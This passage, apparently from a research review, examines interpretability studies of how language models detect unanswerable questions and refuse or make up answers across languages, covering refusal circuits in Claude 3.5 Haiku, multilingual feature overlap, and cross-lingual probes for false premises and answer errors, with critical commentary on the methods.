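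The researchers then changed the features in both directions:

| Person in the prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | "Known answer" features turned up | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan | "Known answer" features turned down | Haiku sometimes gives replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | "Unknown name" features turned up | No refusal |
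| Josh Batson | "Known answer" features turned up | Haiku makes up an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" and "known entity" features turned down | Haiku eventually refuses |

Most of these results fit the proposed circuit, but turning up the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. Perhaps the "known answer" features for such a famous person were still strong enough to prevent a refusal. The near-100% refusal rate in Gemma 2 2B came from steering on names that were already unknown, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

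Lindsey and colleagues also had to change features by large amounts relative to their normal activity to get interesting effects, which they take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. We can't tell from four people's names how often the circuit works.

Errors like the one about Karpathy may be especially hard to train away. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates made-up answers that draw on a model's associations with the subject from those that don't. Karpathy's supposed paper would be the first kind, since it is in the right field. Training models to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors didn't carry over to questions that led to associated ones, which they refused only about 28% of the time. Models trained directly on 1,000 associated errors still refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. The paper attributes this to the hidden states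 behind associated errors, which vary too much from subject to subject for a model to learn a common pattern. If that's right, a single signal for not knowing would miss many of these errors even in English.

Refusing by default isn't universal either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that attempting an answer is the default. A search through 32,768 sparse-autoencoder features found one that produces the opening token of a refusal and has the causal effect on refusing. It found nothing comparable for wrong answers, only features for topic, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer. Made-up answers there look like ordinary attempts to answer, with the fact missing. The paper suggests that the default depends on post-training, the further training that produces a chat model.

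### Features shared by English, French and Chinese

For the multilingual part of their study, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs have similar structures. Features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness, while separate features track the language and select the word for "large" in that language.

They tested this by moving features between prompts. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. The change took effect at about four times the features' normal activity in all three languages. Replacing the smallness features with heat features, again from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Swapping the early features that track language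 changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

A broader test used paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations written by Claude. For each layer and each pair of languages, the researchers calculated the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_\ell = \frac{|A_\ell \cap B_\ell|}{|A_\ell \cup B_\ell|}$$

$A_\ell$ is the set of features in layer $\ell$ that are active anywhere in the paragraph, and $B_\ell$ is the corresponding set for its translation. If 100 features are active in each version and 60 are active in both, the score is 60/140, or 0.43. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers compared the scores with those of unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

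The overlap is highest in the middle layers and low at both ends of the model. It's also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly for English-Chinese and French-Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

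But a feature can be active in two languages without having much influence in both. For the prompts about opposites, 20 of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in all three graphs.

Later work supports the general picture. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. If $p_l$ is language $l$'s share of the text sequences on which the feature is active, the score is

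$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

The score is 0 for a feature active in only one language and 1 for a feature equally active in all five. In the 12-layer models, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. The same pattern appeared in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. It also appeared in a model trained on equal amounts of the four other languages and no English, so a shared space can form without English.

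The languages shared less in the network's first and last layers. The models' tokeniser often broke Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to reassemble. That could matter a lot for recognising names, although Harrasse and colleagues didn't test this.

### Whether models think in English

A shared space could still favour one language. The best-known evidence comes from Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, who studied Llama 2, a family of models trained on text that was about 90% English. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

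$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(U h^{(\ell)})$$

$U$ is the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In one task, the model had to translate words such as the French "fleur" into Chinese. The first 40 layers of the 80-layer version gave nearly uniform probabilities. The English word was the most likely from layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word became the most likely only in the last ten layers.

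Wendler and colleagues are cautious about calling this translation through English, although it looks like it. Through most of the network, the hidden states lay largely in directions that have little effect on the choice of the next token, and the logit lens can't show what those directions contain. They interpret their results to mean that the middle layers work with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones.

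Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make a stronger case for English. They had four larger models write sentences in other languages and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared first. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, a model trained on 23 languages. This happened more often with nouns and verbs than with grammatical words. Steering towards a topic also worked better with directions computed from English sentences than with directions from the output language. An English direction for not knowing might therefore work in French because the model relies on English to process French, rather than because the direction is language-independent.

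The measurement method affects these results. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same hidden states. The logit lens gave English much more weight than a method that compares each hidden state with the typical hidden states of each language. The gap was large in Llama 3.1, but in Apertus, one of the most multilingual models they tested, both methods showed little English in the late layers. The comparison can't establish which method is right, because nobody has an independent record of a model's "internal language".

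In Haiku, English has an advantage at the output. The shared features for largeness have stronger direct connections to English words, while output in other languages depends more on extra features that select a word in the right language. Features that detect an English opening quotation mark also suppress other features that would hold back the English word. Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as multilingual in its middle layers, with English as the default output.

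### The model keeps track of the language throughout

Middle layers can share features across languages and still encode the input language. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes to tell English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German apart in six models. They report accuracy above 90% in every layer after the embedding, the initial lookup that turns tokens into numbers. However, while five models average 93–96%, GPT-OSS-20B averages 85.5%, and only 72% on Chinese. All of these are far above the 20% expected from guessing.

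*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) extended the test to about 200 languages in Llama 3.2 1B. The classifier scored between 0.88 and 0.91 out of 1 in all 16 layers. Translations of the same sentence also clustered by language rather than by meaning. Even in layer 8, 99% of Portuguese sentences were closest to the average Portuguese hidden state.

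Harrasse and colleagues found that shared features peak in the middle layers of this same model. Both can be true if a hidden state holds the meaning and the language as separate parts. Schut and colleagues propose roughly this structure, in which the hidden state for "the capital of Canada" is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for English. When they blended hidden states for the same fact in two languages, the model generally still gave the right answer.

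If the sum holds, it has a useful consequence for probes. Write the hidden state as $h = c + l$, where $c$ is the content and $l$ is a constant for the language. A probe with weights $v$ and offset $b$ then gives

$$v \cdot h + b = v \cdot c + v \cdot l + b$$

The language term adds the same amount to every question in that language, so it leaves AUROC within the language unchanged but can ruin calibration. If $v \cdot l$ is 0 in English and 1 in Polish, a question that scores 0.50 in English scores 0.73 in Polish. With an abstention threshold of 0.7, the model would abstain only in Polish. Real hidden states probably fit the sum only approximately, so the ranking of questions could change too.

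### The missing test for "can't answer"

The refusal experiments used English prompts about four people, and the multilingual experiments used prompts about opposites and ordinary paragraphs. Those paragraphs probably contain few statements by an assistant that it lacks information, so the overlap scores are very weak evidence about the "can't answer" features. The average overlap could be high even if all of those features worked only in English.

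There are reasons to expect either result. Lacking information is an abstract idea, like being an opposite, and Haiku handles opposites with features shared across languages. But Haiku learned to refuse in post-training, and Bayazit and colleagues note that post-training data is often less multilingual than pretraining data. Lindsey and colleagues also found the "can't answer" features by working back from the first token of an English apology, so some of these features might be tied to that wording, like the feature in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that produces the opening token of a refusal.

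A direct test would start with the feature groups already identified in English. Researchers would translate a few hundred questions about known and unknown people into French, Chinese and a language with less training data, such as Khmer, writing the names in the local script. They would then confirm which questions Haiku can answer in each language. If the features are shared, the "can't answer" group should be active for the unknown people and weak for the known ones in every language.

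They would then repeat the interventions. Turning up the English "known answer" features or turning down the "can't answer" features during a Chinese question about Michael Batkin should make Haiku invent a sport in Chinese. As a control, they would change random features by the same amount. Comparing the strength needed in each language would also be informative, as it was for synonyms.

A model with a good familiarity signal in Khmer but no habit of refusing would invent answers. But if Haiku's default refusal carried over to Khmer and its "known answer" features responded poorly to Khmer names, it would decline questions it could have answered.

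The hardest cases would be facts that the model can recall in only one language, like the location of Dharan. The model might recognise the city in both English and Nepali, through shared features, but retrieve the country only in Nepali. If recognising the city is enough to activate the "known answer" features, they would switch off the refusal in English too, and the model would answer without knowing the country, the same kind of mistake it made with Karpathy.

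## Probes for unanswerable questions in eight languages

The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku tested refusals only in English. Xiao and colleagues trained probes for unanswerable questions in one language and tested them in others, using up to eight languages. Their slides give the example of a question about when Apple released its M6 chip, which didn't exist at the time. In English, the model answers that there is no such chip yet, but in Indonesian it makes up a date, 13 March 2025. If the hidden states for the Indonesian question contain the same signal of unanswerability as the English ones, a probe could detect it even though the model gives a made-up answer.

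### Three datasets

The main dataset builds on FreshQA, a set of 600 questions from *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), split equally into four types. Three types have answers that never change, change slowly or change fast. The fourth has false premises, such as "In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open?" (His vaccination status kept him out of the tournament.) Xiao and colleagues had annotators write a second version of each question, making true premises false and false premises true. This gives 1,200 questions, half of them with false premises. OpenAI's GPT-4o translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao, and linguists checked the translations.

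SeaRefuse, the second dataset, has questions about real and invented entities in English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. An earlier version appeared with *SeaLLMs 3* (2024), a family of models built for Southeast Asian languages and trained to refuse questions beyond their knowledge. GPT-4o generated the invented entities, which are people, places, organisations, events and works of art. Some unanswerable questions are ordinary trivia questions with an invented name swapped in. For others, GPT-4o wrote a 120-word story about an invented entity and then four questions about the story. The questions in one language aren't translations of those in another.

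The third dataset contains 6,085 true and false statements per language, on six topics, in English, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, French, Indonesian and Thai. It tests whether hidden states separate true statements from false ones, which is less directly related to what a model can answer.

The labels in all three datasets describe the question or statement, not the model's knowledge. For example, the fast-changing FreshQA question "What is Brad Pitt's most recent movie as an actor?" counts as answerable because its premise is true, but a model with older training data is unlikely to get it right. When Vu and colleagues tested models on such questions, GPT-4 generally did best but never answered more than 15% correctly. So about a quarter of FreshQA's 600 questions are labeled "known" even though models mostly can't answer them.

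### How well a probe works in another language

Xiao and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and checked the results on larger Qwen models with 14 and 72 billion parameters. They trained a separate linear probe for every layer and every language, each time on the hidden state of the question's last token. Then they tested each probe on the same layer in all the other languages, without retraining. (Averaging the hidden states over all the question's tokens worked about as well within a language, at 86.1% against 86.8%, but worse in other languages, at 79.5% against 84.0%.)

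The main results seem to come from the original 600 questions, of which only about a quarter have false premises, rather than from the balanced set of 1,200. The sample command on Xiao and colleagues' code page runs the original set, and the paper mentions about 480 training questions, which is 80% of 600. The percentages in a later experiment also fit a total of 147 false-premise questions. If the main results do come from the original set, a probe that always answers "true premise" gives a baseline accuracy of 75.5%.

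In the early layers, a probe that isn't useful in another language can give almost every question the same label. At layer 3 of Qwen2.5-7B, the Chinese probe scores 25–28% in the six other languages with available results because it labels almost every question as having a false premise. The Khmer probe scores 74–76% in every language, including Khmer, because it labels almost every question as having a true premise.

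At layer 19, where probes transfer best, the results are much better. The averages in this table cover the six other languages, excluding Lao.

| Probe's training language | Accuracy in that language | Average in the other six | Accuracy in Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89% | 81.7% | 79% |
| Chinese | 88% | 81.0% | 77% |
| Vietnamese | 84% | 81.0% | 75% |
| Thai | 85% | 84.7% | 81% |
| Indonesian | 85% | 80.2% | 72% |
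| Malay | 86% | 81.5% | 74% |
| Khmer | 81% | 79.0% | 81% |

The probes average 85% in the language they were trained on and 81% in another, so about three fifths of their advantage over the 75.5% baseline carries over. This is decent evidence that what the probes detect is partly shared across languages.

The English probe's accuracy falls from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer, but little of that drop comes from transfer, since even the probe trained on Khmer reaches only 81% there. Always answering "true premise" would score 75.5%, not far below either probe. The probes from the six other languages average 76% on Khmer, barely above that baseline.

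Probes trained on languages that are common in the model's training data, such as English, lose accuracy in languages that are rare in it, while the Khmer probe is about as accurate in other languages as it is in Khmer. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the features that matter in Khmer are also present in English, but not the other way round. The table supports a weaker conclusion. The Khmer probe loses little accuracy because its accuracy in Khmer is already low, and its average of 79% in other languages is the lowest of the seven. Thai probes transfer best, which doesn't fit a simple ranking by amount of training data.

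Small differences between languages may also be due to chance. An 80–20 split leaves 120 test questions, so an accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of nearly four points. Averaging over several splits would reduce the standard error, but with only 600 questions it would still be over one and a half points.

The available results on the balanced set are for Qwen2.5-14B. Accuracy peaks at only about 66–72%, depending on the method and on whether the model had extra training, compared with 50% for guessing. This is in a way the more convincing result, because every question has a twin on the same topic with the opposite label, so a probe can't succeed just by learning which topics attract false premises.

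Translations of the same question might also end up in both the training and the test data. A probe trained on English could then score well in Khmer by memorising questions, since the middle layers represent translations similarly. This overlap looks unlikely. For one analysis, Xiao and colleagues describe an 80–20 split that keeps each question together with its flipped twin. One of their alignment methods also needs the training sets in two languages to contain the same questions in the same order, so the held-out questions should match as well. An explicit statement that every transfer test used the same split in all languages would still help.

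### Mean shifting and linear projection

To improve transfer, Xiao and colleagues adjusted the hidden states of the target language before applying a probe from the source language. Mean shifting adds the difference between the two languages' average hidden states:

$$h' = h + (\mu_s - \mu_t), \qquad \mu_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{s,i}, \qquad \mu_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{t,i}$$

Here $x_{s,i}$ and $x_{t,i}$ are the hidden states for training question $i$ in the source and target languages. Linear projection instead looks for a matrix $W$ that turns each target-language hidden state into the one for the same question in the source language, as nearly as possible:

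$$W = \arg\min_W \lVert X_s - X_t W \rVert_F^2 = X_t^{+} X_s, \qquad h' = hW$$

The matrices $X_s$ and $X_t$ have one row per question, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The pseudo-inverse of $X_t$, written $X_t^{+}$, gives the least-squares solution with the smallest weights.

A made-up case with two-dimensional hidden states shows the difference. Suppose an English probe answers "false premise" whenever the first number is positive.

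| Question | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True premise | (−1, 1) | (2, 3) | (−1, −1) |
| True premise | (−1, −1) | (2, 1) | (1, −1) |
| False premise | (1, 1) | (4, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| False premise | (1, −1) | (4, 1) | (1, 1) |

In language A, every first number is positive, so the probe classifies all four questions as false premises. The average hidden state is (3, 2) in language A and (0, 0) in English, so mean shifting subtracts (3, 2) from each point. This restores the English values exactly, and the probe then classifies all four questions correctly. Its ranking was already correct before the shift, because the false premises scored 4 and the true ones 2. Mean shifting adds the same constant to every score in a language, so it can fix the threshold but can't change the AUROC.

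In language B, the average is already (0, 0), so mean shifting does nothing and the probe gets two of the four right. Linear projection finds

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which rotates (−1, −1) into (−1, 1) and moves the other three points to their English positions too. The probe is now right every time. But the second number carries the distinction in language B, along a direction perpendicular to the English one. Linear projection can therefore work perfectly when two languages have no direction in common.

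Mean shifting helped a lot in the early layers and little in the later ones. In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, it raised transfer accuracy at layer 4 from 53.10% to 75.57%, roughly the score for always answering "true premise". At layer 18, accuracy rose only from 86.03% to 86.48%, so at that layer the probes for these three languages work on one another's hidden states without much adjustment. The method doesn't need translations. With averages from about 7,000 unrelated questions per language, accuracy at layer 18 was 86.56%.

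Linear projection nearly closed the remaining gap with probes trained in the target language. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the differences between languages have a simple linear structure, but some algebra makes the result much less surprising. If $v$ is the source-language probe, its score on a projected hidden state is, apart from the offset,

$$(hW)\,v = h\,\big[X_t^{+}(X_s v)\big]$$

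The part in square brackets is a probe for the target language. With English as the source and Khmer as the target, for example, $X_s v$ lists the English probe's scores on the English training questions, and multiplying by $X_t^{+}$ finds the weights that best reproduce those scores from the Khmer hidden states. The English probe seems to have been trained on the same questions, so its scores should largely match their labels. Linear projection then comes close to training a new Khmer probe on labels copied from English. That should work well whenever the Khmer hidden states contain a signal that a probe can read, even if its direction doesn't resemble the English one.

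The projection $W$ is also poorly constrained, because with about 480 questions and hidden states of several thousand numbers, many different matrices fit the training data perfectly. A stricter test would learn $W$ from translated text on other subjects, such as news articles, and apply it to questions with false premises. If the probe still worked, we could say that the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions carries over between languages in the same way as other content. Xiao and colleagues suggest using larger translated collections, but for convenience, not as a test.

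They call both methods "training-free", which is true of the language model because its weights don't change. For practical use, they propose detecting a question's language, projecting the question's hidden state into whichever language gives the best results, and applying that language's probe. With eight languages, this would require up to 56 projection matrices. If all the languages shared a single direction, no projection would be needed, though each language might still need its own threshold.

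### Khmer probes that do better outside Khmer

After projection, a probe trained on Khmer does better on the other languages than on Khmer. Xiao and colleagues call this "weak-to-strong generalization", a term for when a strong model learns from a weaker one and outperforms it. They suggest that projecting English into the Khmer space removes details irrelevant to the task.

Their evidence is the number of dimensions over which the hidden states vary. They measured it in two ways, first by counting the principal axes needed to explain 95% of the variance, and then with the participation ratio,

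$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is proportional to the variance along axis $i$. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one axis and 10 if ten axes share it equally. English needs 116 axes and has a ratio of 26.26. After projection into the Khmer space, it needs 87 and the ratio is 19.29. Khmer itself needs 103 and has a ratio of 15.93.

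The numbers are consistent with the explanation, but they don't show that the lost dimensions were noise, and a least-squares fit tends to shrink variation anyway. A simpler explanation follows from the algebra above. Applying the Khmer probe to projected English hidden states amounts to training an English probe on the Khmer probe's scores. English hidden states carry the distinction more clearly (89% against 81% at layer 19), so the English probe can be more accurate than the Khmer probe. The name "weak-to-strong" suits this quite well, and the result is interesting for anyone who has labels only in Khmer, but it doesn't imply that Khmer has a purer version of the signal.

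In Qwen2.5-14B, the best result for Khmer (88.15%) came from a probe trained on Malay at layer 29, and the best for Lao (86.64%) came from a probe trained on Thai at layer 32. These figures are probably somewhat too high, since each is the best of many combinations of layer and source language.

### Fine-tuning on translated questions

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models (trained them further) only on translations of questions. They had GPT-4o translate English questions from SeaRefuse into languages such as Khmer and Lao, then trained the models to translate between two languages. The training data didn't include the answers or labels for which questions were answerable.

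Probes on the fine-tuned models did slightly better. After Khmer-to-English training, average accuracy in the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B rose by 2.3 points to 88%. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on Khmer–Thai or Lao–English pairs raised accuracy in the upper layers by more than 10 points. Those layers mainly prepare the output, and probes on them had transferred poorly between languages before, so the translation training may have made the languages' representations there more similar.

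The gains on SeaRefuse itself were uneven. Probe accuracy in Chinese rose from 93.58% to 95.92%, although the training data contained no Chinese, while English, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese all changed by less than half a point. Xiao and colleagues suggest a "self-defense" mechanism, in which unanswerable questions in a weaker language activate safeguards in the model's strongest one, but the experiment doesn't test this. An obvious comparison would be to fine-tune only on translations of answerable questions, because the same gain would rule out any special role for unanswerable ones. The results also cover only probe accuracy, and a more accurate probe doesn't mean that the model makes up fewer answers.

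### Telling the model that a premise may be false

If the hidden states contain a signal that a question is unanswerable, the model may not be using it when it answers. To check for this, Xiao and colleagues asked the chat versions of two Qwen models the false-premise questions from FreshQA, with and without a hint that the premise might be false. The table gives the percentage of questions the models handled correctly.

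| Language | 7B, no hint | 7B, hint | 72B, no hint | 72B, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.61 | 41.50 | 58.50 | 72.11 |
| Chinese | 36.05 | 45.58 | 60.54 | 70.75 |
| Vietnamese | 19.73 | 44.22 | 61.90 | 68.03 |
| Thai | 19.73 | 32.65 | 55.10 | 67.35 |
| Indonesian | 22.45 | 38.10 | 59.18 | 72.79 |
| Malay | 19.05 | 37.41 | 55.78 | 73.47 |
| Khmer | 8.16 | 11.56 | 33.33 | 44.90 |
| Lao | 0.68 | 2.04 | 31.29 | 38.10 |

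The hint helped in every language. In Vietnamese, it raised the smaller model's score from 19.73% to 44.22%. It helped that model much less in Khmer and Lao, where 2.04% is three questions out of 147.

The technique had been used before. Vu and colleagues had found that several models could reject a false premise if the prompt told them to check for one. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) had combined such hints with probes, on the hypothesis that models encode whether a question is answerable even when they answer it anyway. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) similarly found that probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions better, in every case, than models' own estimates of how likely they were to know the answer. The gap was particularly large in Qwen models, where those estimates had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.66, compared with 0.81 in Llama 3.1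 8B.

But the paper doesn't show that the hint came from a probe. Every question in this experiment had a false premise, so the hint was always right. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a probe could detect false premises in incoming questions and trigger the hint. That system would sometimes also give the hint for questions with true premises, which the experiment didn't include.

The gains are hard to interpret without results on questions with true premises. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) compared methods for handling false premises on both kinds of question in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. The methods that caught more false premises usually also rejected more true ones. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the smaller model in the hint experiment, to check single assumptions without reference text, it rejected 92% of the false ones but accepted only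 26% of the true ones. So a hint might mostly make the model more likely to reject any premise, whether true or false.

Wang and colleagues also checked 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found that about 13% had false premises. At that rate, a gain of 24.5 points on false-premise questions would add about 3.2 points to overall accuracy, and a loss of 3.7 points on the other 87% would cancel it out. A reasonably accurate probe could limit the damage by adding the hint only to questions it flags as suspicious. That is a good reason to build one, but the test would have to include the probe's false alarms.

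### What the probes may be reading

Probes often transfer well between languages when they detect a property that the text states outright. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) examined negation in four languages and six models. Probes in the middle layers detected it perfectly and transferred with high accuracy between most pairs of languages. Negation is part of what a sentence means, so a model that captures a sentence's meaning in two languages will represent the negation in both.

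Probes for false premises could rely on something similar. Under Xiao and colleagues' instructions to annotators, "When did Chris Paul win the second championship?" counts as a false-premise question, but "How many championships has Chris Paul won?" doesn't, since the answer can be zero. A false-premise question must therefore contain a specific assumption, so these questions may have more ordinal numbers, dates and extra details. Translation preserves these features, so an English probe that detected them would work in Thai without using any information about Chris Paul. The balanced set reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it, because the annotators had to add a false assumption to many of the original questions.

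As a control, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares each probe with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its length, topic, keywords and any year it mentions. The probe counts as evidence about the model only to the extent that it does better than this classifier. Xiao and colleagues report no such comparison, but it can matter a lot. On SelfAware, an English set of answerable and unanswerable questions, *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found that a classifier using only the words of the question had an AUROC of 0.87, close to that of a probe on hidden states.

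The problem may be worse in SeaRefuse, where probes score 93–97% in the language they were trained on. Most of its unanswerable test questions come from stories written by GPT-4o, while the answerable ones come from existing question sets such as SQuAD and TyDi QA. The probes could be detecting differences in question style, or how invented a name sounds. The Bielik results suggest that this happens to some degree, since familiarity measures partly separated invented names from real but obscure ones.

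This is probably only part of the explanation. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* also asked the same ordinary questions about real and invented countries. These have almost nothing in common with the philosophical questions in SelfAware, yet some of the signal carried over between the two sets. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested 23 models on more than 60,000 invented terms and names, and a model's abstention rate on them was a reasonable guide to its behaviour on rare, real concepts. The models could often tell that something didn't exist when asked directly, but still made up answers to other questions about it. Tests with invented names also leave out the mistakes a model makes about things it does recognise. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that many of these mistakes look like ordinary recall internally.

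Xiao and colleagues also present three-dimensional plots in which true and false statements form separate layers, with the languages side by side. They chose the axes with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the directions that best separate the groups relative to the spread within each group. They fitted the axis for truth on all eight languages together. The plots show that one flat boundary can roughly separate true from false statements in every language. But the method is designed to find such a boundary, and a probe trained only on English might not find it, so the direct transfer tests at layer 19 are better evidence for a shared signal.

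Labels that are the same in every language also can't be used to test whether a probe tracks the model's errors in each language. Without a hint, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct caught about 45 of the 147 false premises in English, 12 in Khmer and one in Lao. A probe that flagged all 147 in every language would get a perfect score on them, but we couldn't use it to predict which ones the model would miss in Khmer. Testing for that requires labels based on the model's own errors in each language.

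## Predicting errors and difficulty in a language the probe was not trained on

Kyriakou and colleagues ran the closest thing so far to a direct test of a shared signal, because their labels come from the model's own mistakes in each language. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B the same questions in English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. They trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using only the French answers, then applied it to the other five languages. In every language, the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones much more often than chance, but usually not as well as a probe trained on that language.

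### A probe for wrong answers, trained in French

The questions came from MKQA, the set of everyday questions, and Global-MMLU, a translated set of exam questions. The researchers kept only the 4,215 Global-MMLU questions that make sense without multiple-choice options. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models graded the answers and agreed with native speakers on about 90% of a small sample, but they rejected more than a third of the correct Japanese answers in that sample.

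For each answer, the probe takes the hidden state of one token from every layer. It averages these hidden states with learned weights $\alpha_\ell$, which are positive and add up to 1, and applies a linear classifier to the result:

$$\bar h = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, h^{(\ell)}, \qquad p = \sigma(v \cdot \bar h + b)$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is right. Since $v \cdot \bar h$ equals $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\,(v \cdot h^{(\ell)})$, the probe uses the same direction $v$ in all layers and varies only the weight $\alpha_\ell$ of each layer.

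The table gives the AUROC on MKQA for probes that read the last token of the answer.

| Test language | Qwen3, French probe | Qwen3, English probe | Qwen3, own-language probe | Llama, French probe | Llama, English probe | Llama, own-language probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
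| Polish | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

In the five languages other than French, own-language probes average 0.82 in Qwen3 and 0.80 in Llama, while the French probe averages 0.74 and 0.76. The French probe therefore keeps about three quarters of their advantage over guessing in Qwen3, and almost nine tenths in Llama. On the exam questions, it scores between 0.72 and 0.78 in every other language.

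Kyriakou and colleagues trained probes in all six languages and found that ranking broadly gets worse as the test language becomes less similar to the training language, but the individual results are much less consistent. The French probe does better on Russian than on English in both models. In Qwen3, the English probe works well on Japanese and the French probe works poorly, while in Llama the reverse is true. Sampling error can't easily explain differences this large. Qwen3 got only 12% of the Japanese questions right, but with roughly 90 right answers in the test set, the standard error is still only about 0.03.

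Perhaps several directions work about equally well in French but differ in how well they work in Japanese, and training finds one of them more or less by chance. A simpler direction, the difference of means between right and wrong French answers, gives some support for this. Its AUROC on Qwen3's Japanese answers was 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the trained probe. But it scored only 0.67 in French and 0.52 on the Japanese exam questions, so it isn't a reliable alternative.

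These scores are not a tracking test. As in the earlier Greek example, a signal that reflected only what Llama knows in French could score up to 0.92 in Japanese, well above the actual probe's 0.77. The labels would allow a proper test using the questions where Llama's knowledge differs between the two languages, but the overall AUROC mixes those questions with all the others.

### Before or after the answer

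A probe on the last token of the answer can flag a mistake only after the model has made it. The last token of the prompt is a more useful place to probe for abstention, because the model hasn't written anything yet. The French probe's average AUROC in the other five languages drops to 0.67 there in both models. Even probes tested in the language they were trained on average only 0.72 in Qwen3 and 0.66 in Llama, so transfer isn't the main problem.

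Any probe that reads the hidden state before the answer is limited in how well it can predict errors, because the researchers sampled the answers with some randomness, so the same prompt could lead to a right or a wrong answer. A probe on the answer can also pick up on the answer itself, for example if it is oddly generic. That would help it catch errors without being much of a signal for not knowing.

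*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested probes on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and the last token of the answer also worked better in all six of its comparisons. Probes trained on Hindi had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99 on Hinglish, and probes trained on English had 0.88 to 0.94. The Hindi results are weaker evidence than they look, because Singh made the Hinglish questions by swapping English words into the same Hindi questions used to train the probes, which had therefore already seen nearly the same text. The 0.99 is also for Mistral 7B, which had at most 22 of its 2,242 Hinglish answers marked right. Every question came with a passage containing the answer, so the models had to read the answer rather than recall it.

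### What the layer weights show

When reading the last token of the answer, the probe gave the most weight to the middle layers and less to the early layers. The weights were more even for the last token of the prompt. Probes trained in different languages mostly relied on the same layers, and their weights varied less between training languages than between random starting points.

Kyriakou and colleagues then removed three neighbouring layers at a time, by setting their weights to zero or replacing their scores with the same layers' scores from other questions. Removing the middle layers made the probe worse. Removing some of the later layers sometimes improved it in new languages, probably because those layers contain details specific to French. A probe with equal, fixed weights for all layers performed about as well and was affected by the removals in much the same way, so the pattern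 comes from the hidden states and doesn't require learned weights.

These removals, which the paper describes as causal tests, are causal tests only of the probe. Llama and Qwen3 had already produced their answers, and the experiment did not change how they did so.

### Why ranking and calibration transfer differently

On MKQA, the Llama probe trained on French has nearly the same AUROC in Russian (0.78) and Spanish (0.77), but its expected calibration error is 0.11 in Russian and 0.54 in Spanish.

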